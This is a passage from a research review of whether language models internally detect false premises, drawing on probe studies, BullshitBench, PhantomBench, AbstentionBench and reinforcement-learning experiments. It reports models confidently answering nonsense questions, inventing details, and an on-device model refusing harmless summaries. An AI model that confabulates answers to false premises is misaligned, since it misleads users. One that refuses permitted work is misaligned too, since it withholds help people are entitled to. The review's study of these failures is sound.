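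Some of the signal may therefore come from simple cues in the question rather than from working out that it has no answer. A model that replies that cot(−540°) is 0 may be failing to use a signal, or it may have only a faint one. The figure of 0.939 does not settle which, because it combines impossible questions that the models answered with those they objected to, and the claim that models register a problem and answer anyway concerns only the questions they answered.

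Du and Hu also restrict their main claims to formal impossibility, which leaves open whether such signals persist on ordinary false premises. Steering had only weak effects on questions whose answer was missing from a passage, the kind that Slobodkin and colleagues studied. Language models generated the mathematical and programming questions and helped to label the steered replies. Du reviewed the uncertain cases but not every reply. In one check, relabelling showed that the first labels were too generous for 10 of 37 apparent changes, although the main result for that model stayed the same.

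A signal of this quality could also do harm if a model always acted on it. Suppose the scores for the two kinds of question follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.939, a cut-off that catches half of the impossible questions would also flag about 1.4 per cent of the sound ones. If 13 per cent of questions were faulty, as in the sample that Wang and her colleagues took from real conversations, about 84 per cent of the flagged questions would be faulty. If only one in 10,000 were faulty, as in the argument from low priors, more than 99 per cent of the flagged questions would be sound. A model trained mostly on sound questions could therefore have a usable signal and still do better in training by answering.

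## How far a model's internal signals show that it recognises a false premise

Du and Hu found a signal for impossible sums. The Channel question, however, has a premise that contradicts a fact about the world, and the rival views predict different results for questions of this kind. If models lack understanding, as Hofstadter argued in 2022, their hidden states should distinguish false-premise questions from sound ones only through cues in the wording. If models have the understanding but fail to use it, their hidden states should contain information about the false premise that goes beyond those cues and doesn't appear in their replies.

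*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It covers five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters: Google's Gemma 2 2B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

### Right, wrong and unanswerable

Wagner began with SelfAware, a set of questions that Yin and colleagues published in 2023. Its unanswerable questions include matters of taste, philosophical puzzles and unsolved scientific problems, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" Most have no settled answer, which is different from having a false premise.

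Most of the models answered 300 questions, half of them answerable. Wagner sorted the questions into three classes: answerable ones the model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. For each question, he measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. He also used a probe to score answerability from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

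The table gives the average scores for Gemma. Zero is the overall average, and the unit is one standard deviation.

| Class of question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, got it right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, got it wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Gemma's confidence was higher when its answer was right, but about the same on unanswerable questions as on ordinary questions it got wrong. The probe's score barely differed between right and wrong answers but was much lower for unanswerable questions.

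The other models showed much the same pattern. A classifier trained on confidence separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, while the probes reached 0.97 to 0.99. A chatbot that abstained whenever this kind of confidence was low would therefore avoid some wrong answers but still answer many unanswerable questions.

Wagner retrained the probe without the questions the models had got wrong, to check whether it had grouped right and wrong answers together only because its training labels did. The retrained probe still scored the excluded questions much like the ones the models had got right, so it was not simply predicting whether the model would fail.

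### What the wording gives away

SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, so they also differ in vocabulary. Wagner trained a classifier that used only the counts of words in each question, with no access to any language model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.87. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) reached 0.94 with a similar method.

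A program might learn that questions containing "universe" are often unanswerable without representing what the word means. A probe can pick up the same cue, because a model's hidden states record the words of a question, among other things. A probe's near-perfect score on SelfAware is therefore weak evidence that the model recognises anything.

Some of the signal seems to go beyond vocabulary. Wagner wrote factual questions about real countries and about countries he had made up, which are unlike SelfAware's philosophical questions. In Gemma, the only model he tested this way, a probe trained on SelfAware separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.76. A probe trained on his questions and tested on SelfAware scored 0.64.

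On the invented countries, Gemma's confidence in its answers was also a good guide, at 0.90, because its confidence dropped on unfamiliar names. Confidence seems to fail mainly when the words are familiar, as they all are in the Channel question.

Kamiński and colleagues removed from the hidden states whatever they could predict from the words of the question. The remainder still separated answerable from unanswerable questions in the SelfAware dataset, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92. They caution that this reduces confounding but doesn't eliminate it, because the two kinds of question still differ in genre.

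### Real questions from Reddit

A better test uses sound and faulty questions from the same people. CREPE, a dataset Yu and colleagues published in 2023, consists of questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Its annotators judged that about a quarter of the questions contain a false presupposition. Wagner gave each model 500 of the faulty questions and 500 sound ones.

He also asked the models directly, in separate prompts, whether they could answer the question correctly and whether it rested on a false premise. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

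| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking whether it can answer | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | not reported | 0.43–0.67 |
| Counting the words | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.78 |

With most of the vocabulary cues removed, the probes' scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.78, still better than the word count and every outward signal. The models were about as confident when answering questions with a false premise as when answering sound ones. Asking them directly whether a question had a false premise helped only a little, because they tended to rate every question as sound. The middle-sized Qwen model put the probability that a question had no false premise at an average of 93 per cent for sound questions and 84 per cent for faulty ones.

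These results count against the strictest form of Hofstadter's 2022 view, that nothing inside the model distinguishes sense from nonsense. But the signal is weak. If the scores again follow two bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.78, a cut-off that caught half of the false premises would also flag about 14 per cent of the sound questions, ten times as many as at Du and Hu's 0.939.

Even 0.78 may overstate how much the models recognise, because counting words is a crude way to measure how well a question's wording alone predicts a false premise. Hidden states also capture topic and tone, and people may hold more misconceptions about some topics than others. A probe could learn which topics attract misconceptions even if the model hasn't checked individual premises. A stronger control would train the same kind of probe on a model too small to know the relevant facts.

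The figure might also be too low. Annotators do not always agree on what a question presupposes, and no probe can match inconsistent labels perfectly. More importantly, small models may lack the facts needed to identify the false premises. Hu and colleagues checked for such a fact by asking GPT-3 whether tigers lay eggs, but Wagner asked the models only whether each question had a false premise. His figures therefore combine questions for which a model had the relevant fact with questions for which it did not, and only the first group can show that a model failed to use a fact it had.

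Wagner used a standard prompt that asked for an answer in a few words, and cut responses off after 24 tokens. This left little room for an objection, so the models might have objected more often in an ordinary chat. But in a later trial with the same prompt, Llama did not explicitly object to any of 120 false premises, so its signal, at least, came largely from questions it went on to answer.

### Whether one signal covers every fault

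If a model had a general internal signal that something is wrong with a question, a probe trained on one kind of fault should also detect others. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. They began with questions about a passage that might not contain the answer, and told the models to reply "unanswerable" if it did not.

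They calculated a candidate direction at many points in each model, again by subtracting one average hidden state from another. They then added each direction to the hidden state in turn and kept the one that most increased the probability of the first token of "unanswerable".

On new questions from the same four collections, the chosen directions scored an F1 of 76 to 96. They also transferred between collections better than an ordinary probe did. On SelfAware, F1 was 71 to 79, and on CREPE it was 59 to 62, but only after Lavi and colleagues reset the cut-off using labelled questions from the new set. Without that step, F1 fell to between 46 and 57 on SelfAware and between 36 and 46 on CREPE. Even 62 is not far above the 50 that random guessing would score if the two kinds of question were equally common.

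So a direction for "the passage does not contain the answer" has only a little in common with one for "this premise is false". Wagner found a similar overlap, with probes trained on SelfAware scoring 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE.

Other studies have had mixed results when testing probes on question sets they weren't trained on. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes for Gemma 2 were 85 to 90 per cent accurate on the passage questions they were trained on. They also did well on equations with a missing value, but badly on questions about whether the model knew a celebrity's age. Kamiński and colleagues found that probes transferred well between two sets of maths problems with missing information, and between two sets of passage questions. However, probes trained on SelfAware scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths sets, which is close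 to chance.

Vocabulary may again explain part of that failure. After Kamiński and colleagues removed what the words could predict, the SelfAware probes' scores on those maths problems rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. The researchers leave open whether models represent questions nobody can answer separately from questions with missing information.

A signal can also be absent at the end of the prompt because the model has not yet worked out the problem. *Dr. No* (2026) suggests this is why features found on unanswerable maths problems carried over to similar problems but not to questions that require combining several facts. For the same reason, a probe could miss a false premise that takes two steps to uncover.

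### Larger models

Wagner's models are small compared with the systems behind the major chatbots, and his CREPE results show no clear trend with size. With the simplest kind of probe, the models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters both scored 0.74, and the one with 14 billion scored 0.78.

Kamiński and colleagues included two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of question averaged about 0.98 in both, slightly above the smaller models. Probes trained on SelfAware and tested on the maths problems scored 0.55 and 0.52, as close to chance as in the smaller models. But none of the six question sets collected everyday false premises as CREPE does, so the study does not show whether Wagner's main result holds for larger models.

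Models' self-reports may improve more with size than the hidden signal does. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on questions about invented things and questions with false premises. GPT-4 and Claude 2, among the strongest models of the time, refused more often when they gave low ratings. The link was weaker in smaller open models such as Llama 2. If a large model can reliably report that a premise is false, the gap Wagner found between probes and direct questions could close. Testing that on a leading chatbot requires access to its hidden states, which companies generally do not give to outsiders.

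### From a signal to recognition

Even a successful probe leaves open what its signal is about and whether the model uses it. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, illustrates both problems with 85 short statements and questions, among them a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. A probe on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters separated the coherent ones from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 79 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for word counts. (Balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight, so guessing scores 50.)

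But when Lee asked the model to classify the 85 items, it labelled 58 as paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. It seems to have detected that something was odd without identifying what. To reject a false premise, a model must also identify the specific problem, such as the sea being in the way.

Davide and Collovà tested whether Minerva used the information their probe found. The probe distinguished true from false premises with 77 per cent accuracy. When they removed the probe's direction from the computations behind 25 wrong answers, none of the answers became correct, whereas removing the trace of the false name had corrected 11. They conclude that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can detect in it.

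The conclusion is reasonable in general, but this test only weakly supports it. If the direction marks a premise as false, removing it should make the model less likely to object. Strengthening the direction would have been more informative. The test also removed the direction only from the later layers, although the probe had worked best about a third of the way through the model.

When Lavi and colleagues strengthened their direction on the passage questions, the models abstained on 97 per cent of the unanswerable questions, but also on 95 per cent of the answerable ones. Subtracting the direction made the models answer most of the unanswerable questions. The direction clearly affects abstention, but it may represent a decision to abstain rather than the reason for that decision, because Lavi and colleagues selected it for making the models say "unanswerable".

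A model that recognises a false premise should also be able to use that recognition for more than one purpose. Anthropic has reported that once a representation of France is active in Claude, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Similarly, if a model recognised that nobody can walk across the Channel, the same internal representation should help it object to a question that assumes otherwise, explain the objection and answer a direct question about the fact.

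A decisive experiment would start with false-premise questions that a model answers without objecting. Researchers would keep only the questions where the model gets the underlying fact right when asked about it directly, in several wordings. They would pair each question with a version that has a true premise and differs by only a word or two, like the pairs in FalseQA. They would then train a probe on questions about other topics and test whether it could tell the two versions apart.

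If the probe failed, the most likely explanation would be that the model had the fact but never compared the question with it. Hofstadter's side could reasonably call that a lack of understanding. If the probe succeeded, the researchers would strengthen the signal. If the model then said what was wrong with each faulty question and still answered the matching sound questions, this would strongly support the view that models fail to use information they have. If it also objected to the sound questions, as Du and Hu's models mostly did with impossible sums, the signal might only make the model more likely to decline questions in general.

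## Which impossible questions newer models still answer

### Hofstadter's questions, asked again

Newer versions of ChatGPT mostly object to the impossible questions that GPT-3 answered in 2022. An early report of this appears in a comment under *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, the LessWrong post that described the "yo be real" experiment. Relying on another reader's comment, the commenter wrote that ChatGPT "apparently gets the examples from Hofstadter's article right". The comment also mentions Bing's chatbot, so it dates from 2023 or later.

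But ChatGPT gave Bordoloi its answer about Wandratsch in 2023 too. He asked about crossing "entirely on foot", whereas Hofstadter asked about walking. The testers may also have used different versions of ChatGPT, or the difference may have been due to chance. Asking one version both questions many times would have settled the matter, but nobody seems to have done that.

Users have since posted more replies from ChatGPT's free version. In one undated set, it rejected the premises of several questions. It replied that there is no record for walking across the Channel because the Channel is a body of water, that the Golden Gate Bridge has never been to Egypt, and that fried eggs don't eat. It also called Egypt's journey over the bridge fictional or nonsensical.

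Because later models may have learned the right replies to these published examples, only new questions can show whether the failure is fading.

### Nonsense in professional language

Peter Gostev of Arena, a company that ranks AI models, wrote a set of impossible questions called BullshitBench. The second version, described in *BullshitBench v2* (Gostev, 2026), has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. He used 13 techniques to make nonsense sound legitimate, such as "plausible nonexistent framework", "misapplied mechanism" and "specificity trap".

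The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) quotes a question about how a company's switch from tabs to spaces in its code will affect customer retention over the next two quarters. Tabs and spaces are two ways of indenting code, and customers see neither. Like Hofstadter's question about the jelly bean and the violin, this one presupposes an effect where there would be none. The false premise is harder to spot here, because managers often ask how a technical change will affect customers.

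Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each grade every reply. A reply gets 2 points if it clearly rejects the premise, 1 if it points out a problem but still engages with the premise, and 0 if it treats the question as valid. The final score is the average of the three grades.

In early 2026, Arena published results for 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The share of questions they clearly pushed back on ranged from 2 to 91 per cent. The table compares an older and a newer model from each of the three best-known makers.

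| Maker | Older model | Clear pushback | Newer model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 12% | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |

All three makers improved, but not steadily. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 48 per cent before its successor fell back to 37. Among the other makers, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.20 reached 67, while DeepSeek V3.2 managed 13 and Mistral Large only 2. (Arena also states that the top eleven places all went to Claude models, the lowest at 74 per cent, which can't be right if Qwen reached 78.)

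Much of Anthropic's improvement came quickly. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every maker accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Claude models then began to push back more than 70 per cent of the time, and later more than 90 per cent.

Larger models tended to score higher, but size alone doesn't explain the differences. DeepSeek V3.2 (685 billion parameters) scored far below Qwen 3.5 (397 billion). Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense, and that the ability doesn't simply emerge as models grow. The sudden rise in Claude's scores fits this conclusion, but confirming it would require details of Anthropic's training.

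OpenAI's next models did no better. In April 2026, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 clearly pushed back on roughly 45 per cent of the questions, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro on roughly 35 per cent. In May, Gostev added the version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI uses for chat. It clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. It therefore noticed some kind of problem in almost three-quarters of the questions, though the headline figure counts only the clear rejections.

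The same chat model did worse on the 55 questions of the first version, which are about general subjects. It clearly rejected 8 and accepted 27, or about half. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but this result doesn't support the idea that technical vocabulary leads the model to accept impossible questions.

### What the BullshitBench scores measure

The Claude judge shows little sign of favouring Anthropic's models, which lead the ranking, according to *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, a self-published analysis of 8,000 graded replies. It graded them about 0.05 points lower than the other two judges did, on a scale of 0 to 2. The GPT judge graded OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other two did. If the panel favours any maker's models, it is OpenAI's, which still rank below Anthropic's.

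The judges also disagree fairly often. Arena reports roughly 80 per cent agreement, while the *Methodology Critique* found that they were not unanimous on 30 per cent of replies. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.664, just below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Much of the disagreement is over the middle grade, which the Gemini judge gave to only 5 per cent of replies and the other two gave to about 20 per cent. This much disagreement makes small gaps between models meaningless, but it could hardly produce a gap as large as the one between 91 and 48 per cent.

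A more serious objection is that the benchmark's scores depend on how a model replies as well as on whether it detects the nonsense. The grading instructions give 0 to a model that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers, the same score as a model that doesn't detect it at all. One question was about the "fiduciary intensity" of a company's board resolutions, a measure that doesn't exist. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this "is not a standard legal term, but we can define it", and built a scoring system for it. All three judges gave the reply 0.

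That reply is unusually direct evidence that models notice a problem and answer anyway, because the model wrote the problem down. The *Methodology Critique* searched the 3,242 replies graded as accepted nonsense for similar explicit phrases and found them in 194, or 6 per cent. A wider search that included words such as "metaphor" and "analogy" matched about 25 per cent. But these words were more common in replies that accepted the nonsense than in those that rejected it, so they are poor evidence that a model noticed anything.

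The same analysis also recalculated the scores with partial credit for noticing the problem. Raising the 194 explicit replies to 1 point moves the average for OpenAI's models from 0.77 to 0.78 and for Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36. With the wider search, the averages rise only to 0.86 and 1.38. The harsh grading of replies that point out the nonsense but answer anyway therefore explains little of the gap, unless models often detect a problem without stating it.

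The instructions still favour Claude's style somewhat, because the standard is whether the answer outweighs the objection. Claude's replies average about 1,500 characters, compared with nearly 3,900 for models with no known link to Claude, and an objection is easier to miss in a long reply. But that standard may be right for the person asking. Someone who receives a finished scoring system for fiduciary intensity will probably use it, even if the reply began with an objection.

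Training a model to imitate Claude doesn't seem to be enough to make it object to impossible questions. Anthropic says the makers of the Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek models trained them on large numbers of exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million in MiniMax's case. Yet these models averaged 0.65, about the same as unrelated models. Perhaps few of the exchanges contained nonsense, so the models had little chance to learn how Claude responds to it.

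Any ranking based on Gostev's questions has two other limits. He has published the questions, so developers can train future models on them, deliberately or not. All 100 are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

### False claims about politicians

GPT-4o clearly rejected only 12 per cent of the BullshitBench questions, but it rejected 84 per cent of the false claims about well-known people used in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025).

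All the questions in this study were in German, and each placed a party leader at a rival party's conference. One asked whether the AfD, on the far right, resented the fact that its co-leader Tino Chrupalla had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. The researchers combined 23 words or phrases that carry a presupposition, such as "resent" and "after", with three sentence forms, eight pairings of parties and two levels of plausibility. In the more plausible versions the politician did something normal at a conference, such as giving a speech, and in the less plausible ones something odd, such as karaoke. This gave

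23 × 3 × 8 × 2 = 1,104 questions

Each of three models answered every question three times. Seven annotators then read the replies and sorted them into three groups.

| Model | Rejected the false claim | Accepted it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4% | 91.5% | 6.1% |

The paper's text gives Llama's rejection rate as 50 per cent, which can't be right because 50 per cent of its replies accepted the claim and another 34 per cent were unclear. When asked about Chrupalla's language course, Llama replied that the AfD had taken it badly and that some members, whom the question hadn't mentioned, criticised it as cooperation with a party they reject.

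Sieker and colleagues chose claims they expected people to reject at once, so these should be easier to spot than most real mistakes. The same group's study of party positions used less conspicuous premises, and GPT-4o had significant difficulty with those too. Rejecting a claim about a conference speech also requires a model to go beyond what it can know for certain. GPT-4o replied to one question that Lars Klingbeil of the centre-left SPD had not spoken at the CDU conference, reasoning that leading politicians rarely speak at a rival party's conference. This is a sensible inference rather than a recalled fact.

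GPT-4o's two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the annotators of the political study also counted implicit corrections as rejections, while BullshitBench counts only clear rejections. But the gap between 84 and 12 per cent is probably too large for the scoring alone to explain. A model that knows which party Klingbeil belongs to has reason to doubt that he was at the CDU conference, whereas no similar fact helps with the question about tabs and spaces, so the model has to work out that one thing can't affect the other.

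### Invented terms and events

When a question is about an invented name, such as Michael Batkin, a model usually has no contrary fact to draw on. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested this kind of question on a much larger scale, with 62,411 invented terms and names.

The researchers made the fake names by recombining parts of real ones. Their program combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". For events and works, it joined a common pattern to a rarer word or phrase, producing the "Battle for Wagner" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". The researchers kept only the names that never appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, books and academic papers.

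Jung and Gonen then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. Only the first question leaves open whether the thing exists. They counted every reply that did not abstain as a hallucination. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the replies, after a check on 120 of them showed that it agreed with four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

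The table gives hallucination rates for four of the 21 models on about 1,000 of the invented names.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI that ran here at its lowest reasoning setting, shows the sharpest contrast between two kinds of question. It almost never said that an invented event or work existed when Jung and Gonen asked directly, but it usually named a place when they asked where the same thing had taken place. Minerva showed the same pattern with 25 facts. GPT-OSS may not have identified the names as inventions, since a model that says "no" whenever it doesn't recognise a name would give the same denials. Even so, it could have denied that the thing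 existed, which would have been better than naming a place.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's main problem with invented names seems to be failing to recognise them as invented, rather than accepting the question's premise. It vouched for 29 per cent of the names even when the question left their existence open, and the rate changed little when the question presupposed that they existed. On invented technical terms, it behaved more like GPT-OSS, vouching for only 3 per cent of them but explaining the meaning of 35 per cent.

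These names may be hard to recognise as invented because most of their parts are real. Familiar parts such as "Battle for" and "Wagner" could suppress a model's default of declining to answer, as Karpathy's name did in Claude. Jung and Gonen did not examine the models' internal activity, so this is a guess.

Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, hallucinations mostly became rarer as the models grew to 14 billion parameters, then increased again at 32 billion. When asked where an invented event had taken place, Llama's 70-billion-parameter version gave an answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version. The smaller version's low rate is less impressive because it also declined to answer questions about real and common things more often than most of the other models did.

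Specialised training had mixed effects. Google's MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, hallucinated on 47 per cent of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90 per cent for a general model. A medical version of Mistral hallucinated more often than the original (76 against 67 per cent), as did a legal version (90 against 64 per cent). Training on more medical text may make a model better at distinguishing real terms from invented ones, but it may also make the model write fluently about anything that sounds medical.

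Some of the invented terms have plausible meanings. Levamisole, for example, is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a model could reasonably explain "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by the drug, yet that reply would count as a hallucination. The scoring can also miss false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which a model had abstained and found that 11 of them contained false statements about related things.

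Models that abstained more often on invented terms also tended to abstain more often on real but very rare terms (a correlation of 0.76). The correlation with abstention on common terms was much weaker (0.32). Models apparently treat an invented disease much like a real one that hardly appears in their training data. A doctor who asks a valid question about a rare disease therefore faces the same danger of getting a confident but false answer.

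Jung and Gonen noticed that the latest chatbots often search the web before they answer, and that an empty search result helps them to abstain. Searching should work well for the "Battle for Wagner". It is less clear that searching would help with the Channel question, because a search for Channel records returns plenty of pages, all about real crossings. The only closed models in the study were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, both from 2025, so its results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

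### A small model built into the device

Some users also don't benefit from progress in the leading models, because many apps rely on much smaller ones. Apple provides a model with about 3 billion parameters that runs on the user's device and that other developers can build into their apps. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, asked it 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist. They called an answer a confident confabulation if the model answered as though the premise were true and rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100.

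| Model | Confident confabulations |
|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% |
| Ministral-3B | 7.3% |

Because there were only 110 questions, the margin of error for Apple's model runs from 60 to 77 per cent, but the gap between it and the other models is much wider than that range. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Apple's software made its model reply in a fixed structure, while the other three ran on an outside service without that constraint. Those three may also have invented answers with a stated confidence below 80, which would not have counted.

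The three models that did better are all about the same size as Apple's, so small size alone can't explain its result. A general lack of caution can't explain it either. Apple's model wrongly declined only 0.7 per cent of 150 ordinary questions, but it refused 18 per cent of requests to summarise harmless texts, which the other models never refused. When Pandey and colleagues switched on Apple's more permissive setting, the refusals stayed at 18 per cent. A single setting for caution could not correct both problems, because the model was too cautious when summarising and not cautious enough when answering impossible questions.

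The model's own confidence ratings did not help identify wrong answers. They averaged about 99 out of 100 on factual questions and were no higher when the answer was right. Pandey and colleagues also trained a classifier on 15 surface features of about 3,000 confident answers, including length, readability and the number of hedging words. It separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55, so a user reading a single answer from this model has almost no way to tell whether it is right.

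Confabulations are easier to detect by comparing several answers to the same question. Pandey and colleagues had the model answer each question repeatedly, with some randomness, and withheld the answer when its attempts disagreed. Confident confabulations fell from 75 to 3 per cent, and the share of the remaining answers that were right rose from 43 to 83 per cent. The method works because an invented detail tends to change from run to run, as the dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday did. Answering each question this way is slower and takes more computation, which matters on a phone.

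Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree can also only make it abstain instead of confabulating. A user who asked about walking across the Channel wouldn't get an invented record, but wouldn't be told what was wrong with the question either. And if a model made the same mistake every time, for instance by answering that Moses took two animals of each kind, its answers would agree and the check would miss the mistake.

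## Whether reasoning before answering helps

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. If models answer impossible questions because they start answering too soon, writing these steps first should help. The first few words of ChatGPT's reply implied that there was a record for walking across the Channel. A reasoning model could first write that the Channel is open sea, and the rest of its output, including the start of its reply, would depend on that sentence.

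Reasoning may not help if models answer impossible questions because training has rewarded them for solving whatever they are given. Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. If every problem has an answer, training never rewards a model for objecting to the question. A model trained this way might keep reasoning toward an answer even after writing down what is wrong with the question.

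Both predictions could be right, because reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in their training as well as in the reasoning steps they write. Researchers can test the effect of the training by comparing a model before and after it, and the effect of the steps by switching them on and off in one model.

### Before and after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have false premises, such as asking when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. Others lack a necessary detail, ask for an opinion, or concern things nobody knows. The study tested 20 models and used a small Llama model to judge whether each reply abstained, which included asking for clarification or rejecting the premise. The judge matched human labels 88 per cent of the time.

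Two of the reasoning models were retrained versions of ordinary models in the same test.

| Model | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training made two models slightly more accurate but cut their abstention rates by 20 and 28 percentage points. Telling models to question flawed prompts raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, so the training had not completely removed the ability to abstain.

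The test put s1.1 at a disadvantage because Kirichenko and her colleagues stopped its reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and inserted the words "Final Answer:", which make a bare answer much more likely than an objection. One question, cut from a longer problem, was "How many bolts in total does it take?" While reasoning, s1.1 wrote "maybe this is related to the bridge we were discussing earlier", although nobody had discussed a bridge. It settled on the Golden Gate Bridge, then considered the Channel Tunnel. Its reasoning ended in the middle of a sentence about a Chinese dam, and its final answer was 1,000,000.

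Too little reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause. Raising the limit on s1.1's reasoning in steps from 512 to 4,096 tokens made the model more accurate, but its abstention didn't improve on one set of maths problems and got worse on another.

OpenAI's o1 is an exception to the pattern. It abstained on 66 per cent of the unanswerable questions, close to the 69 per cent for GPT-4o, an ordinary model from the same company. It also did better than GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trained o1, so the reason is unclear.

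The kind of training may matter. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 learned by imitating written-out reasoning, while Tülu 3, a series of open models, ended its training with reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. That stage lowered average abstention by only 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger. But it was one stage in training a general assistant, and training that focused more heavily on such rewards could lower abstention further.

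### Rewarding only the final answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct final answer scored 1 point, and anything else, including "I don't know", scored 0. Reinforcement learning makes replies that score below the model's average less likely.

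Before this training, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, declined to answer 30 per cent of a set of unanswerable word problems. Afterwards it declined to answer 8 per cent, and the other three models 1 per cent or less.

Shi and his colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned a point. OpenAI's o3-mini had made these, for instance by deleting a number. Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of the sound problems it attempts. Its average reward per problem would be

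always answering: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

always declining: 0.1 × 1 = 0.10

declining only the unanswerable problems: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46

When trained on the mixture, a model gets the most reward by telling answerable problems from unanswerable ones. The table shows each model's results, in per cent, after training without the unanswerable tenth and after training with it. SelfAware is the set of philosophical and unsolved questions that Wagner used, and GSM8K is a set of answerable school maths problems.

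| Model | Declined unanswerable word problems | Declined SelfAware questions | Right on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 |

The mixture worked well for the three larger models, though their accuracy fell slightly on most sets of answerable problems. The losses were larger on a set of 40 competition problems, ranging from 3 to 10 points across the four models. The smallest model did not reliably decline to answer unanswerable problems until they made up 30 per cent of its training.

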